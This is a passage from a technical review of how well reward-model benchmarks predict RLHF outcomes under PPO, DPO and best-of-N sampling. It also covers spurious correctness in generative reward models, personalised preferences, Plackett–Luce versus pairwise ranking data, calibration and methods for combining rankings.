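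Accuracy mattered up to a point. The three poor reward models, which the team had trained on flipped preferences, produced the worst policies in the Tulu family. But among the nine decent ones, a 19-point difference on the benchmark corresponded to a difference of only 1.2 points after PPO. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark, the second-lowest of the nine.

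This levelling off may be partly due to how the team reported the results. They tried several training settings and reported the score of each policy's best checkpoint. That is reasonable for developers who monitor training and stop at the right time, but it leaves out what happens after that checkpoint. Two reward models can therefore look equally good even if one would have caused overoptimisation much sooner.

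The most surprising results came from the reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had the highest benchmark scores and were the best for best-of-16 sampling but barely improved the policy in PPO. Two of the reward models were trained with the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, but from different base models. The one built on Tulu scored 67.9 on the benchmark and raised the policy to 60.4, while the one built on Llama Instruct scored 72.9 but raised it only to 54.5.

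The Llama-based reward model could evidently identify good responses from this policy, since best-of-16 sampling scored 56.4 with it and 53.8 with its Tulu counterpart. The problem must therefore have arisen in training. The two base models, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, even come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. The team reduced the KL penalty, but the gap remained.

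The experiment doesn't establish the cause, but one possibility is low reward variance on the policy's responses. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives, although they did not show that this explains the failure. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

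A single correlation would be a poor summary of these 17 runs. Across all of them, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72. Without the three deliberately poor reward models, it is −0.72. Among the nine decent Tulu-based models, it is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Using another benchmark would probably not have helped, since these reward models' scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of Frick and colleagues' benchmark correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

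### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

For best-of-2 sampling, the accuracy test and the downstream test are almost the same. The reward model picks the better of two policy responses whenever it ranks them correctly, so its chance of choosing well is its pairwise accuracy on the policy's own responses. With more candidates, the two tests match less closely because only the top-ranked response matters, but the responses still come from a fixed policy.

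Training weakens this connection in several ways. The policy moves towards responses that the test set may not contain, the size of the differences between scores starts to matter, and the outcome depends on the optimiser's settings and on chance. Training on one prompt also affects the policy's responses to others, whereas in best-of-N sampling a bad choice on one prompt doesn't affect the next.

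Wen, Lou and colleagues have some evidence for this last explanation. They measured accuracy and regret separately for each kind of prompt. Under best-of-N sampling, results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics and at most 0.34 with accuracy on any other kind of prompt. Under PPO, mathematics accuracy was the worst predictor of mathematics results, with a correlation of 0.15. They suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO.

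### DPO and 12,190 human votes

The experiments above measured quality with reward models or benchmark tests, while Frick and colleagues used human votes. In the DPO experiment described earlier, visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained with a different reward model. The researchers then compared the votes with the measures that make up their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations.

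One group of measures, which includes pairwise accuracy, uses the benchmark's 16,038 human votes on responses from 20 well-known language models. *System-level correlation* uses Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau to compare the ranking of these models based on the reward model's choices with the ranking based on the human votes. It does not measure agreement on individual votes.

The team's summary of the project, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, gives the scores on hard prompts alongside the results of the human vote:

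| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | System-level Spearman | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
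| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

On these figures, pairwise accuracy correlates with the Arena score at 0.71, and system-level Spearman at −0.05. Across the benchmark as a whole, the team also found that pairwise accuracy was the best predictor and that the system-level correlations were nearly useless.

Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 language models better than the other eight reward models did, but it matched the fewest individual votes. Each language model appears in about 1,600 pairs, so many mistakes on individual responses cancel out in the totals. They don't cancel out in the same way in DPO, where the reward model compares responses from a single language model and each wrong label becomes a training example. System-level correlation may still be the right measure for a judge that ranks language models.

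The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. The team had picked all nine from popular models near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the models' scores there covered only a narrow range. Within this group, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the human vote, but because the range was so narrow, this doesn't mean that a low RewardBench score is desirable.

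Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the human vote. With nine reward models, the uncertainty is very large. The standard way to calculate it is to convert the correlation $r$ to

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ reward models. Here $z$ is 1.02 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt 6$, or 0.41. The 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.22 to 1.82, and converting back gives a correlation between 0.22 and 0.95. The benchmark might be an excellent guide or a poor one.

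Even this interval is probably too optimistic. The team calculated correlations for seven measures on seven categories of human-labelled prompts, or 49 combinations, and for further measures on questions with checkable answers. The best of so many results is likely to be partly due to luck. A fair test would apply the chosen measure to new reward models.

### Which test items are most informative

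Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's lowest category score predicted the human vote better than its average score. They put the scores for six categories, including coding, mathematics and easy prompts, on a common scale, then compared the reward models by their lowest score, their highest score and points in between. For nearly every measure, lower points gave higher correlations, and the correlation for pairwise accuracy reached 0.80 near the bottom. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the same nine reward models, and the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is too small to matter by itself.

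Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether the prompts in the accuracy test need to resemble those the policy will receive. They had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts or replace them with new ones of the same kind. Under PPO, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and downstream results fell steadily as the share of altered prompts grew. Rewording had less effect under best-of-N sampling.

They also tested whether the responses should come from the policy itself, as the case for testing the reward model and policy together would suggest. The results were mixed:

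| Source of the test responses | Correlation, best-of-N | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, the policy | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The policy's own responses gave the best predictions for PPO and the worst for best-of-N sampling. Most of the differences are small, and the correlations varied by about 0.04 from one sample of responses to another. This is weak evidence either way, but it suggests that collecting responses from the policy isn't enough to make an accuracy test reliable.

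The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The team sorted many responses to each prompt by true reward, then built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Pairs of a middling and a poor response were the most predictive for best-of-N sampling, while pairs of a very good and a middling response were the most predictive for PPO. The team attributes this to PPO optimising the policy harder, so that it produces more high-scoring responses and depends more on the reward model's ability to rank them. A benchmark made of obviously good and obviously bad responses would therefore be of little use for predicting PPO results.

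### Equal accuracy, different errors

Accuracy would be a much better predictor if every reward model made the same kind of error. Wen, Lou and colleagues worked out what would happen if all errors were random noise. They started from Gao and colleagues' noise model, in which each extra point of score brings an average true gain of $d$, the true reward's share of the score's variance. The team calculated the relationship between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple exact form:

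$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt d$$

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a $d$ of 0.10, 75% to 0.50, and 90% to 0.90. If errors were purely random, a developer could calculate the expected gain from the accuracy. For a reward model that ordered 75% of pairs correctly, each one-point increase in its score would raise the expected true reward by half a point.

Some experimental results did not fit this curve. When the team treated the reward model with no flipped labels as the truth, optimising the others with best-of-N sampling hardly ever reduced the true reward. When they treated the one with 15% flipped labels as the truth, the true reward eventually fell for nearly all of the others, even at similar levels of accuracy. Random noise alone doesn't cause such a fall, so these reward models must have had other kinds of error too, even though the team had created the differences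 between them by flipping labels at random.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, looked for such errors in *generative* reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other for accuracy on each of three benchmarks. The team then used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on tests of reasoning, coding and general ability, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

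The written reasons may explain this. A reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained with that model would learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues call a correct choice made for the wrong reasons *spurious correctness*. They measured it by having Gemini-3-Pro compare the written reasons for each choice with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had the wrong reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

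They then defined a stricter measure, the *fidelity score*, which counts a choice only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. They compared it with ordinary accuracy as a predictor of how well policies turned out:

| Benchmark | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE human preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 |

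This contrast comes from only seven reward models, and RRM-32B accounts for much of it. Without RRM-32B, the correlation for ordinary accuracy rises to between 0.65 and 0.81, and the correlation for the fidelity score falls to between 0.81 and 0.92. The fidelity score still has the higher correlation, but by a much smaller margin. Two of the remaining six reward models had been trained to give reasons that matched the references, so they are not an independent test of the measure.

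A comparison within the study is more convincing. The team trained two versions of Qwen3-8B as reward models, rewarding one for correct verdicts alone and the other for correct verdicts with matching reasons. Both versions scored about 89–90% on RewardBench 2, up from 82.7% for the original Qwen3-8B. But the policy trained with the verdict-only version averaged 57.6, slightly worse than the 58.1 obtained with the original as reward model. The policy trained with the matching-reasons version averaged 59.7.

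The references are another weakness. Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of them after being given the correct label, and it also judged whether the explanations matched the references. Its judgements agreed well with human ones, but the team checked only 53 examples. The approach also works only for reward models that give reasons. Most produce a single number, so a tester would have to find their shortcuts another way.

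### When preferences are personal

Accuracy could also fail to predict downstream results because the test measures the wrong preferences. Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench to test whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. It has 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the asker cares about. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response to satisfy the list and another to avoid it. Human raters rated both kinds of response highly for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On a five-point scale for meeting the personal requirements, the responses written to satisfy the list averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

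Reward models were normally given only the question and the responses, without the list or the user's history. Their highest accuracy in any subject area was 75.9%. This is well above chance because most people share some personal wishes, such as clear advice. When Gemini-3-Flash was given the list, its accuracy rose to about 98–99%.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts downstream results by using six reward models with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger Qwen model judged the responses against each user's list. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and downstream results was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Correlations were lower for two older sets of personalised preferences, between 0.03 and 0.14.

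Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark is a reliable guide to downstream performance. With six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The team points out that each accuracy score has a narrow confidence interval because it rests on roughly a thousand pairs, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

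They also report an NDCG of 0.92, but their version of this measure gives most of the weight to first place. Because the benchmark correctly identified the best reward model, internlm2-7b, the NDCG couldn't have fallen below 0.90 even with the other five in the worst possible order. The benchmark placed internlm2-1.8b last, with an accuracy below 50% in one subject area, yet this reward model came second in both downstream tests.

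The PPO runs were also erratic. The policy trained with one Skywork reward model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society, while the untrained policy scored about 0.14 on both. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, which may have made such failures more likely.

### Why the correlations differ

| Study | Reward models | Use | Measure of quality | Correlation with accuracy |
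|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Mostly checkable answers | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Mostly checkable answers | 0.72, or −0.72 without three poor models |
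| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Benchmark tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Language-model judge | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Language-model judge | 0.37 |

Some of these are Pearson correlations and others Spearman, but this matters less than which reward models are included. Including very bad ones almost guarantees a high correlation, because nearly any test can distinguish them from good ones. If the relationship between accuracy and results is linear with constant noise, cutting the spread of accuracy to a third would reduce a correlation of 0.87 to about 0.51. The test would be just as good, but the reward models would be harder to tell apart.

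Developers usually choose among several reward models that score well, rarely between a good one and one trained on reversed labels. The evidence that accuracy predicts downstream results is weakest for choices among high-scoring models. The weak correlations for ordinary accuracy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* fit this pattern, since many of its reward models worked about equally well.

The studies also differ in how closely the accuracy test matches the measure of quality. Wen, Lou and colleagues used the same artificial "truth" to label the test data and to judge the policies. RewardBench 2 and its downstream tests both deal mainly with correctness. Frick and colleagues compared votes from Arena visitors with later votes from the same site. Accuracy would probably correlate less with quality than in any of these studies if a reward model were tested on one group's preferences and used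 to serve another.

Only Frick and colleagues measured the final result with human votes, so the direct evidence that accuracy predicts what people will prefer comes from nine reward models, one base model and DPO. None of the PPO experiments here used human judges, although accuracy seems to predict results least reliably under PPO.

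## Full rankings or pairwise comparisons

In most ranking tests, a reward model orders two responses to a prompt. Annotators could instead rank four, five or nine responses to the same prompt, and the reward model would have to reproduce the whole order. A longer ranking contains many more pairs. It gives a better test for the money spent on annotation, and better training data, but the advantage is much smaller than the number of pairs suggests.

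### Ranking as repeated choice

The standard model of a full ranking is the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, a response with score $r$ has a chance proportional to $e^r$. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the steps:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

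Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights $e^r$ are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The chance that A comes first is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. B then has to beat only C, with a chance of 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The order A>B>C therefore has a probability of about 0.49. The same calculation for every order gives:

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A>B>C | 0.486 |
| B>A>C | 0.216 |
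| A>C>B | 0.179 |
| C>A>B | 0.066 |
| B>C>A | 0.029 |
| C>B>A | 0.024 |

A is above B in three of these orders, with a combined probability of 0.731. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same probability for a score difference of 1, and Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce are identical when there are only two responses. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) notes that a program can also draw a Plackett–Luce ranking by adding random Gumbel noise to every score and sorting the results.

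### Six pairs are not six pieces of evidence

The $K(K-1)/2$ pairs in a ranking of $K$ responses are not independent. An annotator who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but if the three pairs in the example were independent, there would be a 13% chance of one.

Counting every pair as separate evidence therefore makes a test look more precise than it is. For a reward model that orders responses at random, Kendall's tau for one ranking of $K$ responses has a variance of $2(2K+5)/(9K(K-1))$, whereas the average over $m$ separate pairs has a variance of $1/m$. By this measure, a ranking of four responses provides as much evidence as about 4.2 separate pairs, although it contains 6, and a ranking of nine provides as much as about 14, although it contains 36.

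Some prompts are also harder than others for real reward models, which makes results from the same prompt more alike. Suppose a model gets 75% of pairs right on 500 prompts with four responses each. Treating all 3,000 pairs as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. If results for pairs from the same prompt have an average correlation of 0.2, the true margin is about 2.2 points. Testers can allow for this by resampling whole prompts rather than individual pairs when they calculate the margin.

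Ouyang and colleagues encountered this problem when training InstructGPT's reward model. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs and so affects up to eight updates. They instead treated all the pairs from a ranking as one training example and averaged their losses, which improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. This also saved computation, because the model scored each of the nine responses once instead of scoring both responses in each of 36 pairs. But averaging gives a ranking of nine no more weight than a ranking of four, so longer rankings get too little weight rather than too much.

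### More responses or more prompts

Wen, Lou and colleagues used ten reward models to test whether accuracy predicts downstream results better when each test prompt has more responses. They first compared five responses per prompt with two. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure and the share of the possible gain that the policy kept, and how much that correlation varied across samples of responses.

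| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| NDCG, five responses | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| Kendall's tau, five responses | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Chatterjee's ξ, five responses | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |

Every ranking measure did better with five responses than accuracy did with two, but the gains were small, and the choice among ranking measures hardly mattered. Only one gain was larger than the spread of the two-response test, and only slightly. It came under best-of-N sampling with Chatterjee's ξ, a newer coefficient that measures how closely one variable determines another. The clearer benefit is that Kendall's tau varied less than half as much from one sample to the next.

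This comparison favors longer lists because they had more responses in total. The team therefore fixed the total number of responses and varied the number per prompt. For example, 1,000 responses could cover 500 prompts with two responses each or 200 prompts with five each. Adding responses per prompt usually helped more than adding prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But fixing the number of responses doesn't account for the work of ranking them, since 200 rankings of five contain 2,000 pairs and 500 rankings of two contain only 500.

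The fairest of the three comparisons fixed the annotation budget, measured in pairwise judgments. The team simulated annotators who compared two responses at a time and sometimes made mistakes, following the Bradley–Terry model. A sorting algorithm turned these judgments into rankings. For best-of-N sampling, more responses per prompt still helped, but with a limited budget the benefit faded quickly as the lists got longer. For PPO, the team found no significant advantage.

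The earlier calculation helps explain why. Sorting five responses takes about seven comparisons, so a budget of 700 comparisons covers either 700 separate pairs or 100 rankings of five. Each ranking is worth about six separate pairs, so the 100 rankings are worth about 600, slightly fewer than the 700 that could be collected directly. The separate pairs also cover seven times as many prompts.

### What ranking costs an annotator

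Counting comparisons probably overstates the work needed to rank responses. Annotators may spend much of their time reading, and ranking five responses means reading five texts, while judging seven separate pairs means reading 14. This is the practical case for InstructGPT's ranking method.

However, long lists are harder to judge. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, cite earlier advice that people should rank no more than seven options, because they can hold only so much in mind. InstructGPT's longest lists had nine. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, add that people may struggle to give a full ranking when the differences are subtle, and that fatigue limits how long they can keep ranking. Neither team measured these effects. The best length for a list of chatbot answers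 is therefore unknown and presumably depends on how long the answers are.

Annotators don't have to rank every item. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that learning from a ranking of the top $m$ items in a set can be up to $m$ times as efficient as learning only which item won. In experiments on simulated driving and a lunar lander, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that a reward function could be learned as well from rankings of three options as from choices of the best of five. *Listwise Reward Estimation* builds a long ranking from simple comparisons, using binary search to place each new item in the existing list. This takes about two comparisons per item. It then trains on the implied pairs with an ordinary pairwise loss.

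### Training on whole rankings

A developer with a set of rankings can fit the Plackett–Luce model to each whole ranking, or split the rankings into pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model. The second method, which InstructGPT used, is called *rank-breaking*. Zhu and colleagues compared the two in a simplified setting where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which is similar to retraining only the last layer of a language model. They proved that both methods approach the correct weights as the data grow. With enough data, fitting whole rankings gives more precise estimates.

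Their variance formulas also show how much more precise it is. For responses of equal quality, a ranking of $K$ is worth $2(K - H_K)$ separate pairs if fitted whole, where $H_K = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$, and $3K(K-1)/(2(K+1))$ if split:

| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Worth if fitted whole | Worth if split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
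| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting a ranking of four responses into pairwise comparisons loses only about 6% of its information, and splitting a ranking of nine loses about 12%. Most of the benefit comes from having the ranking rather than from how developers fit the reward model to it.

These figures hold only for large datasets. For limited data, the error bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for the whole-ranking fit gets worse as $K$ grows, while their bound for the split version does not. They attribute this to a loose proof. They also give an example with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because the data cover some responses poorly, and full rankings have the same weakness. They propose penalizing responses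 that the data rarely cover.

Later work proved that longer rankings can help. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that three earlier guarantees, including the one from Zhu and colleagues, failed to improve with the length of the ranking. They designed an algorithm that chooses which responses a person should rank. It starts with the pair it is most uncertain about and keeps adding responses as long as the average uncertainty doesn't fall. If people rank $K$ responses in each of $T$ rounds, and the reward depends on $d$ features, the average loss of true reward is at most about

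$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Moving from pairs to rankings of five therefore gives the same guarantee in 40% as many rounds. But $KT$ is simply the total number of responses that people see, so 200 rankings of five and 500 separate pairs have the same guarantee. The proof shows that a longer ranking is worth more, not that it is worth more per response read. Lee and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can reduce the loss faster than in proportion to $1/K$, which leaves room for a stronger result.

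In their experiments, rank-breaking worked better than the whole-ranking fit. It also reduced the computation needed to choose responses, because the algorithm no longer had to average over possible rankings. This is consistent with the result from Zhu and colleagues, which describes the limit of unlimited data, but it means developers shouldn't expect the whole-ranking fit to do better in practice.

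Katkuri and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked images of the arm by how close it was to finishing a task. The team trained reward models on these rankings, either whole or split, and then used the reward models to train the arm. A baseline used the same number of queries with only two images in each. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

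| Training data and method | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, whole | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 3, split | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, whole | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 4, split | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, whole | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 5, split | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Separate pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |

Only one of the nine comparisons between whole and split rankings looked significant (rankings of five on the button task, $p = 0.045$), and it was no longer significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. With five runs each, the experiment could not have detected a difference the size of the one in the earlier table. More surprisingly, the robots trained on separate pairs did about as well, even though a ranking of five implies ten times as many pairs as a query with two images.

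Developers can also train a policy on rankings without a separate reward model. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) extends preference optimisation to choices among several responses and rankings of the top few.

### When the Plackett–Luce assumption fails

The whole-ranking fit is more precise only if people choose as the Plackett–Luce model assumes. Under the model, the odds of picking A over B are always $e^{r_A - r_B}$, whatever other responses are available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Near-duplicate responses violate this assumption.

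Suppose half of users prefer an answer in prose and half prefer one in bullet points, so the two answers tie. Now add a second bulleted answer nearly identical to the first. People who like prose rank the prose answer first, and everyone else ranks it last. Each pair is still a tie, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the pairs correctly gives prose a 50% chance against either bulleted answer. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the whole rankings gives it only a 44% chance. Responses sampled from one policy are often near-copies of one another, so this could plausibly matter in RLHF. Rules such as Borda's and Kemeny's combine rankings without assuming the Plackett–Luce model.

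Full rankings contain information that pairs lose. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which all six orders of three items are equally common, but a model predicts A>B>C a third of the time, C>B>A a third of the time, and each of the other orders a twelfth of the time. The model correctly predicts a 50–50 split for every pair but gives the wrong probability for every full ranking. Pairs alone therefore can't distinguish a public split into two camps from an indifferent one. Full rankings can, but the Plackett–Luce model can't represent the split, because it must give equal scores to three items that tie in every pair, which makes all six orders equally likely.

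The team also found signs of this problem in two datasets of real rankings. Predictors trained separately on each pair gave fairly reliable probabilities for pairs, but the probabilities became unreliable when the team converted these predictions into a Plackett–Luce model.

### What a ranking leaves out

Full rankings don't show how good the responses are in absolute terms. Like Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce uses only the differences between scores, so nine excellent answers and nine terrible ones can produce the same ranking.

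A single ranking also doesn't record margins. A>B>C looks the same whether A is slightly better than B or far better. If many people rank the same responses, the margins can be estimated from how often they disagree, but most training prompts have only one ranking, so the reward model has to infer the margins from other prompts. The margins matter more for PPO than for best-of-N sampling.

*ResponseRank* tries to recover margins from evidence that annotators leave behind anyway, such as how long they took. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. The method uses Plackett–Luce in an unusual way, to rank comparisons instead of responses. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B after 1.2 seconds and C to D after 2.3 seconds. The first preference counts as stronger. If the reward model's score gaps for the two pairs are $s_1$ and $s_2$, training maximises

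$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an artificial last-place item with a score of 0, which pushes both gaps to be positive. The second factor is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for C over D. With only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry. Some annotators are slower than others, so the method compares times only within groups, such as one person's answers.

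To test it, the researchers introduced a measure that correlates the sizes of the true and predicted score gaps, ignoring which response scores higher. On simulated data, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data. Shuffling the response times removed the benefit, so it came from the times. But the simulation assumed that stronger preferences produce faster answers, and real response times may follow that pattern less closely.

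Margins are also unreliable when preferences are nearly unanimous. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider data in which 99% of people prefer A to C and 2% prefer C to B. Two reward models fit the data almost equally well, but the first puts the chance of A being preferred to C at 99.99% and the second at 98.01%. For A over B, a comparison not in the data, the first predicts 99.5% and the second 50%. (The paper's text gives 96% for the first, but its formula gives 99.5%.) The predictions differ this much because, near certainty, a tiny change in probability means a large change in score. The gap between the scores of A and C is 9.2 in the first model and 3.9 in the second.

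Xu and Kankanhalli found the same fragility in the Plackett–Luce model, although Katkuri and colleagues describe them as proving that it is strictly less severe there. That doesn't help in this example, because Plackett–Luce makes the same pairwise predictions from the same scores. Adding a response of middling quality would help more. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to D and 90% prefer D to C. If the two models were each 1% out on A over D, in opposite directions, their predictions for A over B would be 65% and 60%. A ranking that includes D provides both comparisons, but so would two well-chosen pairs.

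### Calibration on four-way choices

A reward model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 70% of the responses it gives a 70% chance of being the best should be the best. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across groups of predictions with similar probabilities.

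The four-way questions in RewardBench 2 allow this to be tested on more than pairs. Thies and colleagues used the first step of the Plackett–Luce model to turn each reward model's four scores into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the top response a 61% probability of being the correct one. Doubling the scores raises this to 85% but leaves the order, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. Only a calibration test could show which scores are more realistic.

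Well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The team suggests that because a small slip makes a mathematical answer completely wrong, a reward model's confidence is a weaker sign of whether the answer is correct.

It is unclear whether calibration improves the policy. In Wen, Lou and colleagues' experiments, expected calibration error correlated at only 0.17 with best-of-N results and 0.06 with PPO results, far below the correlations for any of the ranking measures. The ten reward models they tested differed mainly in how many training labels the team had flipped, so the result might not hold for reward models that differ in other ways. Thies and colleagues leave the downstream effects to future work.

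### Asking a model for a whole ranking

A reward model that scores each response produces a full ranking automatically. A general-purpose language model can instead read all the responses and write out a ranking, as GPT-5.6 Luna did for the robot. This takes little compute, but the ranking may depend on details that shouldn't matter.

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured this with 1,097 sets of four responses. Language models wrote the responses in deliberately different styles, then wrote a prompt to suit each one. For example, the prompt for a formal, terse definition of armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. The last column of the table shows how often a reward model put all four responses in the same order under all three wordings.

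| Model and method | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Same order for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, whole ranking | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, whole ranking | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole ranking | 58.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, one response at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
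| DeepSeek-V3.2, one response at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Skywork reward model are almost equally accurate, but rewording the prompt changes Qwen's ranking far more often. Larger models are less sensitive to rewording, but they are still affected by it. Zhou and Li suggest that having a model write out one of 24 possible orders in a single pass magnifies the effect of small differences in the prompt. Rating one response at a time makes the larger models more consistent but less accurate.

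The consistency measure is strict. Only one of the four responses suits each prompt, and a model fails if it swaps any two of the other three, even when there is little reason to prefer either. Some of the instability is therefore harmless for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the top response. It is more serious for a developer who trains on the whole ranking, because half of the pairs in a ranking of four compare two of the lower three responses.

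## Combining rankings into a consensus and a latent score

Reasonable methods of combining conflicting rankings into one reference can give different results, so a reward model that looks better under one method can look worse under another.

### Majority, Kemeny and Borda

Suppose five people rank three responses to a prompt. Three people rank them A>B>C and two rank them B>C>A.

**Pairwise majority** compares responses two at a time and ranks the one more people prefer higher. A beats B by 3 votes to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0, so the reference ranking is A>B>C.

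**Kemeny ranking** picks the order that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings, added up over all the people. A>B>C matches three people's rankings exactly and disagrees with each of the other two on two pairs, so its total is 4. B>A>C has a total of 5 and B>C>A has 6, so Kemeny also gives A>B>C. These disagreements are the discordant pairs in Kendall's tau, so the Kemeny order has the highest average tau with the individual rankings. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, which a computer can check quickly, but much longer lists need a faster method than checking every order.

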